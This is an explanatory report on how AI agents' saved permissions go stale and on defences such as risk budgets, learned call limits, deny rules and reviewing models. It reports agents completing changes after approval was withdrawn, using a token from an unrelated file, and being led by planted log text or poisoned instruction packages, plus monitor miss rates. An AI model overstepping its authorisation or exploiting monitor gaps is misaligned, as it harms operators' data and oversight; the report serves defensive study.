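### What can change under an entry

The entry `delete_records:table=tmp_*` lets the maintenance agent empty temporary tables without asking. Any of the five changes below could make it unsafe.

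| What changes | Why the entry was reasonable | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | `delete_records` saved a copy of each table before emptying it | An update removes that step |
| The resource | `tmp_returns` held leftovers from an import | The returns team starts keeping its only records there |
| The credentials | The agent's database account could delete only from tables that the import had created | An administrator gives the account full rights to fix another job |
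| The model | The model checked that the import had finished before it emptied a table | A new model skips the check |
| The person or task | An engineer approved the clean-up for a one-month data migration | The migration ends and the engineer leaves the company |

In each case, the agent sends the same call as before and the harness matches it to the same entry. Pan and colleagues' formula would still score the call 13.2, so the score wouldn't reveal that the trade-off behind the entry has changed. A change to the tool, the table or the account can increase the damage from a mistake, and a new model can make mistakes more likely. Once the task ends, the operator still bears the risk but no longer benefits from the entry.

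Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, list several other changes, including new subagents, text stored in the agent's memory, and weaker safeguards around the agent. They think a change in a task's phase is especially easy to miss. An agent that moves from testing software to deploying it may have the same model, tools and settings, but its next action can do far more damage. They don't measure how often any of these changes happens.

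### How often tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools that MCP servers first offered with those in their latest versions. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. A modification can be as small as a reworded description, so these figures don't show how many approvals became unsafe. Even rewording can matter, though, because the model reads the description when choosing a tool.

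Version numbers don't reliably show when a tool has changed. For *ProbeID* (2026), researchers sent the same calls to tools on 16 MCP servers over 77 days. From day 22 onwards, the same seven tools gave responses that differed from their original ones, but every server's recorded version stayed the same. An operator who had tied an approval to the version number would have had no reason to review it. On day 69, another tool's response changed because of a change on the researchers' own computer. They left it out of their count, but it would matter to an operator because the resource that an approved tool works on had changed.

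The public registry of MCP servers doesn't help operators find such changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 72,606 version records, covering 21,643 servers, as of August 2026. None contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. To find out later whether the definition of `delete_records` has changed, the retailer has to save a copy when it approves the tool.

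Agent products have also kept applying approvals after changes that should have ended them. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw in which an agent did something its approval didn't cover. The vendors have fixed all 17. In 12 cases, the product applied the approval too widely, though nothing had changed since it was given. In the other five, the approval outlasted a change, such as a rewritten script, a folder link that pointed somewhere new, or a stricter policy that came into force while an approved action was waiting to run. Advisories cover only problems that somebody found and reported, so the count can't show how common these failures are.

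### Whether the agent notices

Santos-Grueiro tested how five models act when an approval no longer applies. Each of the 18 tasks ended in a lasting change to a service, which the instructions allowed only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval was withdrawn or one of the conditions changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check the current status.

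The table shows in how many of 36 runs the agent completed the task through an unauthorised change. The figures for Claude Fable 5 exclude runs that Anthropic's API refused to answer.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

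The results without a signal look worse than they are, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14 runs, its ordinary tools would have revealed the change. GPT-5.6 still went ahead in eight of these and Sonnet in nine. The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, but most didn't look for the information themselves. GPT-5.6 used the status tool after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Sonnet used it in only 12.

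The maintenance agent gets no notice when the returns team starts using `tmp_returns`, so the operator can't count on the agent to stop. A record of successful tasks wouldn't reveal the problem either. Santos-Grueiro also withdrew approval during three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service work. The benchmark gave full credit for the changes that agents made afterwards, because it checks only whether the database ends up in the right state.

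It is more reliable for the service to recheck the approval and its conditions at the moment it makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, this check took less than a millisecond on average and blocked every unauthorised change. It blocked them all by design, because the same rule determined both what the service blocked and what counted as unauthorised. Such a check can enforce only the conditions that somebody has written down.

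### How long saved approvals last

When a user chooses "don't ask again" in Claude Code, how long the approval lasts depends on the action. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* states that approval for a shell command lasts "permanently per project directory and command", while approval for file edits lasts until the session ends. According to Anthropic's newer documentation, the permanent rule covers future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. If a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command that empties a database table, Claude Code can therefore run it again months later without asking.

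One click can also create several entries. When a user approves a line that joins several commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each command that needed approval, up to five. It normally stores these rules in a local settings file that Git ignores, so, as ctx's *Claude Code Permission Hygiene* points out, the file gets no code review or automated check.

Claude Code merges the allow rules from all its settings files, so removing a stale rule from the project's settings has no effect for an engineer whose personal settings contain the same rule. The `/permissions` command lists every rule with the file it came from, so the engineer can find the other copy. According to Anthropic, an organisation can also make its centrally managed settings the only source of permission rules.

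According to OpenAI, Codex saves an allowed command in the user's own rules file so that future runs can skip the prompt. Codex reads this file at startup along with any project rules, so an approval given in one project can carry over to another. Mistral's Vibe Code lets the user approve an action once, for the session, or always. Mistral advises users to remove connections and credentials when a project ends.

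Some approvals are hard to withdraw. *How Agents Ask for Permission* examined Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026 and found no way within the app to revoke access once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it when reopened. Of the 21 research systems the study reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them as circumstances change or letting them expire with age.

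### How entries pile up

People add entries when a permission prompt annoys them, but they have no similar reason to remove entries. *Claude Code Auto Mode* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an allowlist that grew to dozens of rules this way and was never audited. *Claude Code settings.local.json Cleanup* (Baseworks, 2026) reports that one team cut the file on a single computer from 52 entries to 21. These are only two accounts, but they suggest how long such lists can get.

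A simple model shows why length matters. Suppose that each entry has a 5% chance per year that the conditions behind it change, and that these changes are independent. The chance that a list of 40 entries contains at least one stale entry after a year is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

The 5% rate is illustrative, not measured. At that rate, the list would contain two stale entries on average after a year. A list of 52 entries would have a 93% chance of containing at least one, and a list of 21 would have a 66% chance. Shortening a list helps, but even a fairly short one needs regular review.

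Changes often aren't independent. If all 40 entries relied on the same backup system, a single failure of that system would remove the justification for the whole list. There might be a 95% chance that no entries became stale and a 5% chance that all of them did, though the average number of stale entries would still be two.

If the retailer reviews its list once a year, an entry that goes stale stays in force for about six months on average, or roughly 180 nightly runs. With quarterly reviews, the average falls to about six weeks, or 45 runs.

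### Expiry dates and permissions that end with a task

An expiry date keeps a forgotten entry from lasting forever. AgentShield supports expiry dates for suppressed findings, and a harness could do the same for allowlist entries. A permission rule in Claude Code consists of a tool name and an optional pattern, with no field for a date, so an operator would have to track the dates elsewhere.

The facts behind an entry can change long before it expires. If the returns team starts using `tmp_returns` on the second day of a 90-day approval, the entry is unsafe for the remaining 88 days. The evidence behind an approval can also become outdated before its expiry date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a genuine, unexpired evaluation of version 17 of a harness, which no longer applies once the agent has moved to version 18.

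Shorter periods reduce this risk but create more work. With a 90-day limit, a list of 40 entries would need about 160 renewals a year, or three a week. That could bring back the fatigue and broad approvals that come with too many prompts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that an approval can expire in the middle of a job, which forces a new request without restoring the context of the original.

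Another option is to end a permission when the work that needed it ends. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system that does this for coding agents. In its main example, an agent has to carry a new setting from one file into another. The system grants access to the second file when the agent reaches that step, withdraws it when the step is done, and refuses any later attempt to use it.

Companies rarely manage employees' permissions this closely. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that they settled for role-based permissions because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work. This approach suits one-off jobs such as the data migration. It helps less with the nightly clean-up, because software that reissued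 the same permission every evening would keep doing so after the permission became stale, unless it checked the facts each time.

### Approvals tied to a fingerprint

A fingerprint ties an approval to the content the operator reviewed. Wang and colleagues' security monitor, whose scoring formula appeared earlier, also reviews packages of instructions and scripts before an agent first uses them. It stores each review under an identifier derived from the package's content and the version of the review policy, so a change to either requires a new decision.

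For the retailer, this would mean that any update to `delete_records` suspended its allowlist entry until someone reviewed the new code. The update that removed the saved copies would no longer go unnoticed. But harmless updates would also trigger a review, which might wrongly block them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the package review wrongly blocked between 5.7% and 7.5% of clean packages, depending on the reviewing model.

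A fingerprint covers only the content that goes into it. If `delete_records` runs on another company's server, the retailer can fingerprint the tool's description but not its code. Repeating known calls, as in *ProbeID*, can reveal changes in behaviour, but the retailer would need a disposable table to test a deletion tool this way. No fingerprint of the tool would show that `tmp_returns` now holds live records.

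A fingerprint can also include too much. Zhang and Zhang point out that an approval tied to the agent's exact state would lapse after many harmless changes, while one tied only to the list of tools would stay valid even after changes to the model's instructions or the phase of the task. They propose specifying, for each approval, which kinds of change leave it valid. The retailer's entry, for example, might stay valid when a tool for reading tables is added but lapse when the model changes.

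Regular checks can catch some of what fingerprints miss. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the descriptions in an MCP registry for 89 days and recommends both tying approvals to content and periodically rechecking everything. Rechecking only the servers that had changed before would have missed too many changes.

### Unused entries, owners and reasons

Removing unused entries is a simple way to shorten a list, and it also prevents them from becoming active again. A firewall rule for a retired server does nothing until someone gives the server's address to a new machine, and an allowlist entry for a deleted table does nothing until someone reuses the name. Agents add a further risk because they may look for another route when their first attempt fails, as the PocketOS agent did when it used a token from an unrelated file. An agent that does this could use an old permission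 that every employee has forgotten.

Recent use doesn't show that an entry is still justified. The maintenance agent uses its entry for temporary tables every night, so a clean-up that removes unused entries would always keep it, even after the returns team had moved its records into one of those tables. The same clean-up might remove an entry for a safe, necessary job that runs only once a year. Usage data can help an operator decide which entries to question, but someone still has to check whether the reasons for them still hold.

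That is much easier if the entry has a recorded owner and reason. According to OpenAI, Codex rules can include a justification and examples of commands that the rule should and shouldn't match. The examples can reveal a mistake in the pattern, but not a change in what an approved command does. Someone also has to read the justification, so when an engineer leaves, the retailer should reassign that engineer's entries or remove them.

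An entry's reason is most useful when somebody can test it. "Approved for the nightly clean-up" gives a reviewer little to check, but the retailer can verify all three facts in "The import rebuilds these tables, the harness saves a copy first, and no other team writes to them." Software could check some of them before each run. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends this kind of continuous validation, with automatic revocation when an agent no longer meets the conditions for its access. If the harness found that the returns team had written to `tmp_returns`, it could suspend the entry and prompt its owner before deleting anything.

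## Many approved actions in a row

Even when an allowlist entry is narrow and up to date, a harness usually applies it to one call at a time. Under the entry for temporary tables, the thousandth deletion of the night gets the same approval and the same score as the first. Some damage results only from the combined effect of many calls, so checking each call separately will miss it.

### How acceptable calls add up to harm

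In the earlier example, where one deletion in 1,000 was wrong and restoring a temporary table cost $20, checking each call wasn't worthwhile. But if the agent gets stuck in a loop and makes 1,000 deletions in a night, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. That assumes independent mistakes, but an agent that repeats an action will probably repeat its error too. A thousand restorations could also cost far more than $20,000, for example if storage for the saved copies runs out.

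Repeating an action can do harm even when no single call is a mistake. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to restart a service. Text planted in a log makes the agent restart it repeatedly, and although each restart follows the rules, together they keep the service down.

In other cases, whether an action is safe depends on what the agent has already done. The retailer loses nothing if the maintenance agent deletes an old backup while the original table exists, and it can restore the original from the backup if the agent deletes that instead. An operator might reasonably approve either action, but an agent that does both destroys the data permanently.

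### A shared risk budget

One way to catch repetition is to give the whole task a risk budget and charge every call to it. Pan and colleagues, whose cost formula gives an irreversible deletion 13.2, set the budget at 20 in their main tests. Before each step, their system calculates what is left:

remaining budget = 20 − cost of the steps so far

The system then estimates the risk of the next step and compares it with the remaining budget. If the risk is lower, the step runs. If they are equal, the step runs and the task then ends. If the risk is higher, the system rejects the step and has the agent choose a different action. After several failed attempts, it returns a fixed safe reply and ends the task.

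The estimate is the average of the worst outcomes, as described earlier. Suppose a deletion has 200 possible outcomes. In 190 of them the harm is 2, and in the other ten a colleague's work disappears and the harm is 40. The ordinary average is 3.9, well within a budget of 20, but the average of the worst ten is 40, so the system would reject the step.

The table below shows how allowlist entries affect the budget when the maintenance agent repeats one deletion. It uses only the rule-based cost and assumes that every possible outcome of the call costs the same.

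| Treatment of the call | Charge per deletion | Deletions that fit within 20 | First deletion over the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost | 13.2 | 1 | The second, at 26.4 |
| 50% discount | 6.6 | 3 | The fourth, at 26.4 |
| 80% discount | 2.64 | 7 | The eighth, at 21.12 |
| 99% discount | 0.132 | 151 | The 152nd, at 20.064 |
| Exemption | 0 | No limit | None |

For a run of identical calls, an 80% discount has the same effect as a budget five times as large. An operator who chose the discount to avoid one unnecessary prompt may not have intended that. Raising the threshold for asking about a single call avoids this side effect, provided the harness still counts the full 13.2 against the budget.

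An exemption is worse because an exempt call adds nothing to the total, however often the agent makes it, so the whole budget stays available for other actions. After seven deletions with scores reduced by 80%, only 1.52 of the budget remains, too little for a deletion from the customers table at its full score. After a thousand exempt deletions, the agent still has all 20, which is enough for one.

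### Tests with and without the budget

Pan and colleagues tested the budget on Agent Security Bench (ASB). In a direct attack, the malicious instruction is in the user's request, while in an indirect attack it is in something a tool returns. In the table, the first percentage is with the budget and the second is without it.

| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
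|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 43.50 / 87.75 | 13.95 / 45.50 | 58.25 / 54.00 |
| Qwen2-72B | 48.35 / 99.75 | 17.05 / 27.25 | 22.00 / 23.00 |
| GPT-4o | 40.35 / 73.25 | 45.65 / 73.75 | 79.50 / 80.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.40 / 81.25 | 42.25 / 73.50 | 94.75 / 94.50 |
| Average | 45.2 / 85.5 | 29.7 / 55.0 | 63.6 / 62.9 |

The budget roughly halved the attack success rate and hardly affected ordinary work, but almost half of the direct attacks still succeeded. The system needed 2.34 times as much computation as an agent with no defence, mostly because it generates many possible outcomes for each step.

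This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adding up risk across steps, because removing the budget also removes its block on any single step with an estimated risk above 20. In a separate test that comes closer, Pan and colleagues removed the part of the system that models how each action changes the risk of later ones. The average attack success rate rose from 45.2% to 57.2% for direct attacks and from 29.7% to 37.8% for indirect ones. Considering the sequence therefore seems to help, but less than the table suggests.

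Replacing the worst-case estimate with an average had a larger effect. Direct attacks then succeeded 78.9% of the time, and the agents completed only 58.9% of their tasks when not under attack. In this test, focusing on rare, severe outcomes was better for both safety and ordinary work.

### Limits learned from past runs

An operator can't easily judge a budget of 20 without knowing how much the agent uses on a normal night. Du and colleagues instead base their limits on earlier runs of similar tasks. A language model sorts past requests into categories, and the system records each run's number of tool calls, number of calls that change data or contact an outside party, and number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). It sets each limit at the 95th percentile, which about 95% of the past runs stayed within.

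The system also allowlists the tools that past runs used and blocks any others. Calls to allowlisted tools still count towards the totals. If the user's request sets its own limit, such as "at most three emails", the system enforces it strictly.

The learned limits are softer. When a call would exceed one, the system holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the limit by half. The agent can then propose the same call again. If the maintenance agent started with a limit of 10 deletions, it would be paused 12 times before reaching 1,000 and could continue each time. Du and colleagues designed this response for agents running without supervision, and they expect the system to ask the user instead when one is present.

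They tested the whole system on four benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 for DTap, which covers 14 fields of work, and GPT-4.1 for the other three. Each pair of percentages below gives the result without the system first, then the result with it.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7 / 16.5 | 65.7 / 69.1 | 80.7 / 80.4 |
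| AgentDyn | 53.7 / 1.4 | 55.1 / 57.3 | 68.3 / 63.3 |
| AgentDojo | 62.5 / 0.0 | 58.2 / 76.9 | 86.0 / 83.6 |
| ASB | 46.8 / 0.0 | 47.5 / 59.0 | 77.8 / 80.0 |

Most of the improvement came from rules about single calls. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, checking each call against the user's request cut the rate of successful attacks from 53.7% to 22.4%. Then adding enforcement of totals stated in the request cut it to 9.1%, adding the list of tools cut it to 5.9%, and adding the learned limits cut it to 1.4%. On DTap's telecoms tasks, the learned limits didn't change the rate, which was already down to 6.4%.

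Another experiment involved no attacker, so it is more relevant to ordinary mistakes. Agents had to fetch information from the web, but the page was missing or the site refused requests because it had received too many. Agents then searched places the user hadn't authorised in 10 of the 12 runs with a missing page and 2 of the 18 runs with refused requests, but never with Du and colleagues' system in place. They credit the running totals, since each extra attempt looks reasonable by itself. But the other rules were also active, so it's unclear from this experiment how much the totals contributed.

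Counting calls also ignores how much each call deletes, so emptying a table of ten million rows counts the same as deleting one row. Pan and colleagues' budget can deduct more for a dangerous call, but a count is easier for an operator to understand and doesn't depend on an accurate risk score.

### When the order matters

Neither a budget nor a count reliably catches an agent that deletes both a backup and its original. Suppose the scorer treats each deletion as an ordinary write, because another copy exists, and gives it a score of 7.8. The two deletions total 15.6, which is within a budget of 20. But once the backup is gone, deleting the original is irreversible and should score 13.2. That would bring the total to 21.0, and the system would reject the second deletion. The harness has to record what the first call did to score the next one correctly.

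NEXUS, the plan-checking system described earlier, can keep some memory of this kind. Hossain and colleagues extended it to track, across a session, the sensitive items the agent has exposed, the permissions it has collected, its repeated unsafe attempts and its total cost. They tested the extension on 120 sessions they had written. In 95 of these, the danger was clear only from several turns together, as when an agent reads private data and later sends it out. The other 25 were legitimate.

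NEXUS missed the critical turn in all 95 unsafe sessions without the memory, but caught all 95 with it and raised no false alarms in the legitimate sessions. The result is this clean partly because the sessions were designed around the features that NEXUS tracks, and the researchers haven't yet tested it on records from real agents. With only 25 legitimate sessions, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 14%. No session type covered deleting a backup before its original, so NEXUS might need another rule for that.

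Commercial tools have been slower to connect calls in this way. Microsoft wrote in April 2026 that its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source program that checks agents' tool calls against a policy, "does not yet correlate sequences of individually-allowed calls". Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and to post to the messaging service Slack. The agent could post the customer list to a public channel without breaking either rule. Microsoft suggests capping the number of tool calls until the toolkit can evaluate sequences.

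The toolkit has since gained related features. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes a limit on the combined activity of several agents. If three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls within a minute, the total of 105 exceeds a limit of 100, and the toolkit slows them down. This would catch a sudden burst, but an agent that deleted one table a second would make only 60 calls a minute, so it could delete 3,600 tables in an hour without reaching the limit.

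Siddique also describes a feature that has an agent submit its planned actions for approval, then compares the agent's actual actions with the plan. A person who saw both deletions in one list might notice that the backup was among them. But if the person approved the plan anyway, both deletions would match it. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment that covers releases up to version 4.1.0, still lists the failure to connect allowed calls to one another as a risk, so these additions don't seem to have solved the problem.

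### Long jobs that are supposed to be long

One objection to budgets is that they stop legitimate work. If the maintenance agent has 12 temporary tables to empty, their full risk scores add up to 158.4, and a budget of 20 would stop it at the second table. Harmless steps also use up the budget. A plain read scores 0.4 under the rule-based formula, so 50 reads would end the task before the agent had deleted anything.

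Exempting the deletions would remove the limit altogether. Raising the budget to 160 would let the agent empty all 12 tables but not a thirteenth, though the agent could also use the 160 on the customers table. A separate limit of 12 deletions from temporary tables would avoid that, and the ordinary budget would still apply to everything else.

The measurements so far suggest that a suitable limit only slightly reduces how many benchmark tasks an agent completes. Pan and colleagues tried budgets from 5 to 10,000 and found that small ones rejected too many harmless steps, while large ones let more attacks through. They settled on about 20 as the best compromise. That figure came from tests on the same benchmark, so it may not suit other work. The tests also didn't vary the length of the tasks. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.2 completed 76.43% of its tasks with their system and 76.91% without it.

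Du and colleagues got more mixed results. When they added the learned limits to their other rules on AgentDyn, the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 70.0% to 63.3%, and the share completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. The first drop could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. On the telecoms tasks, both shares rose slightly. Setting the limits at the 80th percentile instead of the 95th didn't reduce the number of tasks completed without an attack on either benchmark, probably because an agent can continue after a pause.

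Their system also handled long tasks better than DRIFT, a defence that checks calls against a policy it updates as the agent works. As runs grew longer, both kept successful attacks rare, but agents using the learned limits completed more tasks. This is encouraging, though a benchmark task with many different steps differs from a job that legitimately repeats one deletion hundreds of times.

Learned limits also depend on a representative history. When Du and colleagues built their rules from artificial requests instead of the benchmark's own, attack rates barely changed, but the share of ASB tasks completed without an attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. The artificial runs determined the list of permitted tools as well as the limits, so either could have caused the drop.

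The retailer could have a similar problem with real records. If the agent clears many more tables at the end of each month, that job makes up about 3.3% of its nightly runs. A limit at the 95th percentile would therefore treat every month-end run as abnormal. Putting the job in its own category would help, but a year of records would contain only 12 runs. With fewer than 20, Du and colleagues' method sets the limit at the highest value so far, so one run that cleared far too many tables could, if nobody noticed, set the limit for the following year.

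## Checks that stay in force for allowlisted actions

Du and colleagues count calls to allowlisted tools towards their learned limits, so the limits still apply to those tools. Operators can keep several other checks in force for allowlisted actions, though each has drawbacks.

### Rules the harness reads before the allowlist

A hard rule holds only if the harness reads it before looking for an allowlist entry. Agentao, the harness that Jin and colleagues built, decides on each call in this order:

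1. Refuse the call if it fails a fixed safety check.
2. Refuse it if the agent is in read-only mode and the tool can change something.
3. Refuse it if it breaks a restriction on the current run.
4. Apply the operator's first matching rule, which may allow the call, ask a person or refuse.
5. Apply the first matching rule of the current permission mode.
6. If no rule matches, ask when the tool requires confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

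An allowlist entry takes effect at step 4, so it can override the mode's rules and the tool's own request for confirmation, but not steps 1 to 3. If the retailer forbids the nightly run from touching the customers table, even an entry for all of `delete_records` can't let the agent empty that table with that tool. The last step gives less protection, because a deletion tool runs without confirmation if no rule covers it and its developer forgot to require confirmation. Jin and colleagues describe three example uses but give no measurements, so it's unclear how often the fixed checks stop harmful calls or harmless ones.

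Docker lets users set rules for all their agents or for a single one, and a deny rule at either level overrides an allow rule at the other. Developers can also add guard hooks, small programs that run before any permission rule. A guard's refusal is final, and if it asks for confirmation, a person has to give a new answer. The retailer could write a guard that asks for confirmation whenever another team has written to a table since the last import, and the allowlist entry for temporary tables wouldn't prevent the request.

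Of Claude Code's two kinds of hard rule, only deny rules cover allowlisted calls. They take precedence over allow rules and apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission prompts. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that they can't override a deny rule set in centrally managed settings. But according to Anthropic, an extension the user has installed can still approve some calls that match a deny rule.

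Hard denies, the other kind, are written instructions to the model that reviews actions in auto mode. They apply even when the user asks for the action, and by default they forbid sending code or secrets outside the organisation. But according to Anthropic, the permission rules are applied first. An allow rule for `delete_records` therefore lets a call on the customers table run even if a hard deny forbids deleting customers.

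The retailer could fix this with a deny rule for the customers table, but it would need one for every table worth protecting and might forget some. It could instead remove the allow rule and describe the nightly clean-up in a written exception. The reviewing model would then check every deletion, applying the hard denies before the exception.

Claude Code also ignores allow rules when it recognises that a command would delete the user's home directory, the working directory or a top-level system folder. In auto mode, Claude Code asks the user in the terminal and refuses the command if there is no answer within two minutes. The check covers only two deletion commands and can miss some uses of them. An allow rule can still approve a command that the check misses.

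Allow rules in settings files also can't pre-approve changes to Claude Code's own configuration. Otherwise, an agent with permission to edit files could add entries to its own allowlist.

Hard rules also block some legitimate work. If the retailer's agent can never delete customer records, an engineer has to handle customers' requests to erase their data. That extra work is reasonable for a rare action that could do serious damage, but it would be too much for a routine one.

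### A stricter test for lowering a score

ClawSentry, the security monitor from Wang and colleagues, makes it harder to lower a risk score than to raise one. It first describes each call by its effect, including the target and scope, so a shell command and a `delete_records` call that empty the same table get the same description. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a language model reviews many of the uncertain ones.

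The model can raise a call's risk freely but can lower it only with a clearance for that call and effect. A clearance to empty `tmp_import` tonight wouldn't cover emptying `tmp_returns`, or emptying `tmp_import` tomorrow. No clearance can cancel a finding from the hard rules. If the model is unavailable, the decision from the fixed rules stands, and a call that needed the model's review doesn't run without a clearance.

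A wrongly raised score leads to an unnecessary question or a failed job, while a wrongly lowered one can lead to a lost table. An ordinary allowlist entry can cause the second error because it lowers the score of future calls that nobody has seen.

ClawSentry also restricts who can grant trust. An operator can record what a session's task requires, but the monitor accepts that record only through channels the operator controls, so a customer can't widen the agent's authority by typing "this agent may delete anything" into a delivery note.

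Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry on SkillsSafety, a benchmark of 155 cases in which an agent uses a package of instructions and scripts that an attacker has poisoned. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Agent and model | Without ClawSentry | With ClawSentry |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 12.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 15.0% |
| Claude Code with GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 12.4% |
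| Claude Code with MiniMax-2.7 | 34.2% | 9.1% |
| Kimi CLI with Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7% | 10.2% |

The figures without ClawSentry come from the benchmark's published results. In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues ran all the conditions themselves and added an open-source set of rules that check each call against fixed patterns. Attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time with no defence, 57.1% with the pattern rules and 8.6% with ClawSentry. Most allowlists also match single calls against patterns, a method that barely reduced successful attacks from poisoned packages in this test.

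None of the tests removed only the clearance rule, so it's unclear how much that rule contributes. Wang and colleagues did remove two other parts. Attack success rose from 12.7% to 23.7% without the review of packages before their first use, and to 19.3% without the monitor's memory of its refusals. That memory helps the monitor recognise when an agent is trying to get the same result another way. This is useful alongside an allowlist, because an agent that can't delete a table with one tool may find an approved tool that can.

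ClawSentry hardly affected ordinary work. When the packages were harmless, agents completed 98.7% of their tasks with the monitor and 100% without it. These tasks were easy, so the monitor might reduce completion more on harder ones.

ClawSentry reduced task completion more when packages were poisoned, by 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points. In a sample of 60 cases, the agent completed 50.0% of the tasks with a clean package, 31.7% with a poisoned one, and 25.0% with a poisoned one and ClawSentry. Poisoning alone therefore lowered completion by 18.3 points, and ClawSentry lowered it by another 6.7. Wang and colleagues attribute the 6.7 points to excessive blocking, but the difference is only four tasks and could be due to chance. The tests also blocked every call that ClawSentry would normally refer to a person, so an agent might complete more tasks in a deployment with someone available to review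 those calls.

The tests may overstate how well the monitor works, because the operator's settings gave it each task's required output location in advance and the attackers hadn't designed their attacks to get past it. The tests also involved malicious packages, so they don't measure how well ClawSentry catches an agent's ordinary mistakes.

### A model that reviews what an action does

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model to review actions in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no without explaining its reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same information again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the fast filter, so the slower review adds little to the overall cost.

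Anthropic tested both stages in March 2026 on ordinary calls by its employees, real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter and slower review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower review prevented about 810 wrong blocks in 10,000 ordinary calls. But it only receives actions that the fast filter has flagged, so each miss it adds is a dangerous action that the filter caught and the review let through. On these figures, more than half of the missed overeager actions were let through this way.

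For a destructive tool, an operator might prefer to hold every call the fast filter flags. If the maintenance agent makes 12 deletions a night and the 8.5% rate applies to them, the harness would wrongly hold about one a night for an engineer to check in the morning. The number could be higher, because the filter probably flags deletions more often than ordinary calls.

The reviewing model evaluates what an action would do as well as how the agent has worded it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model examines the script's contents, which an allow rule for Python scripts can't do.

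Even so, the model has limited information. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because they could make a bad action look justified, and the results of tool calls, because they might contain planted instructions. Anthropic found that including this material made the model worse at catching overeager actions. Without it, though, the model has no information about what is in `tmp_import` or whether a colleague has started using it. A developer can supply such facts through a hook, which could report when someone last wrote to the table.

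According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), Codex's reviewer does read shortened tool results and can run read-only queries. The paper tests reviewers on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, each with a known set of permitted targets. As its title indicates, reviewers check permissions better when told explicitly what the user has authorised. The retailer could therefore give its reviewer the names of tonight's temporary tables instead of the general instruction to tidy up.

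Authorisation is also where Anthropic's model erred most often. As described earlier, it treated one request or approval as consent to something larger. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the model's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

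According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user's approval counts only if it names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers only one action. If the user tells the agent not to do something, the restriction lasts until the user lifts it, but it can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

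By default, the reviewing model also blocks an agent from deleting files in shared temporary folders when it selects them by wildcard or age, but lets it delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session. The retailer's `tmp_*` pattern resembles the wildcard that Anthropic blocks. A list of the tables that tonight's import created would be safer, because it would leave out any table the returns team had made.

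Anthropic reported in August 2026 that changes to auto mode had cut the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7% when Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Most of the improvement came from giving the model more facts, such as whether a code repository was public.

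The 7% isn't directly comparable to the earlier 17% because the cases were different. The model caught 83% of the real overeager actions, 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and 93% of Apollo's attacks. An operator shouldn't assume any of these rates applies to database deletions.

In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even when Claude Code ran without permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the result mostly reflects how well the models themselves resist injection.

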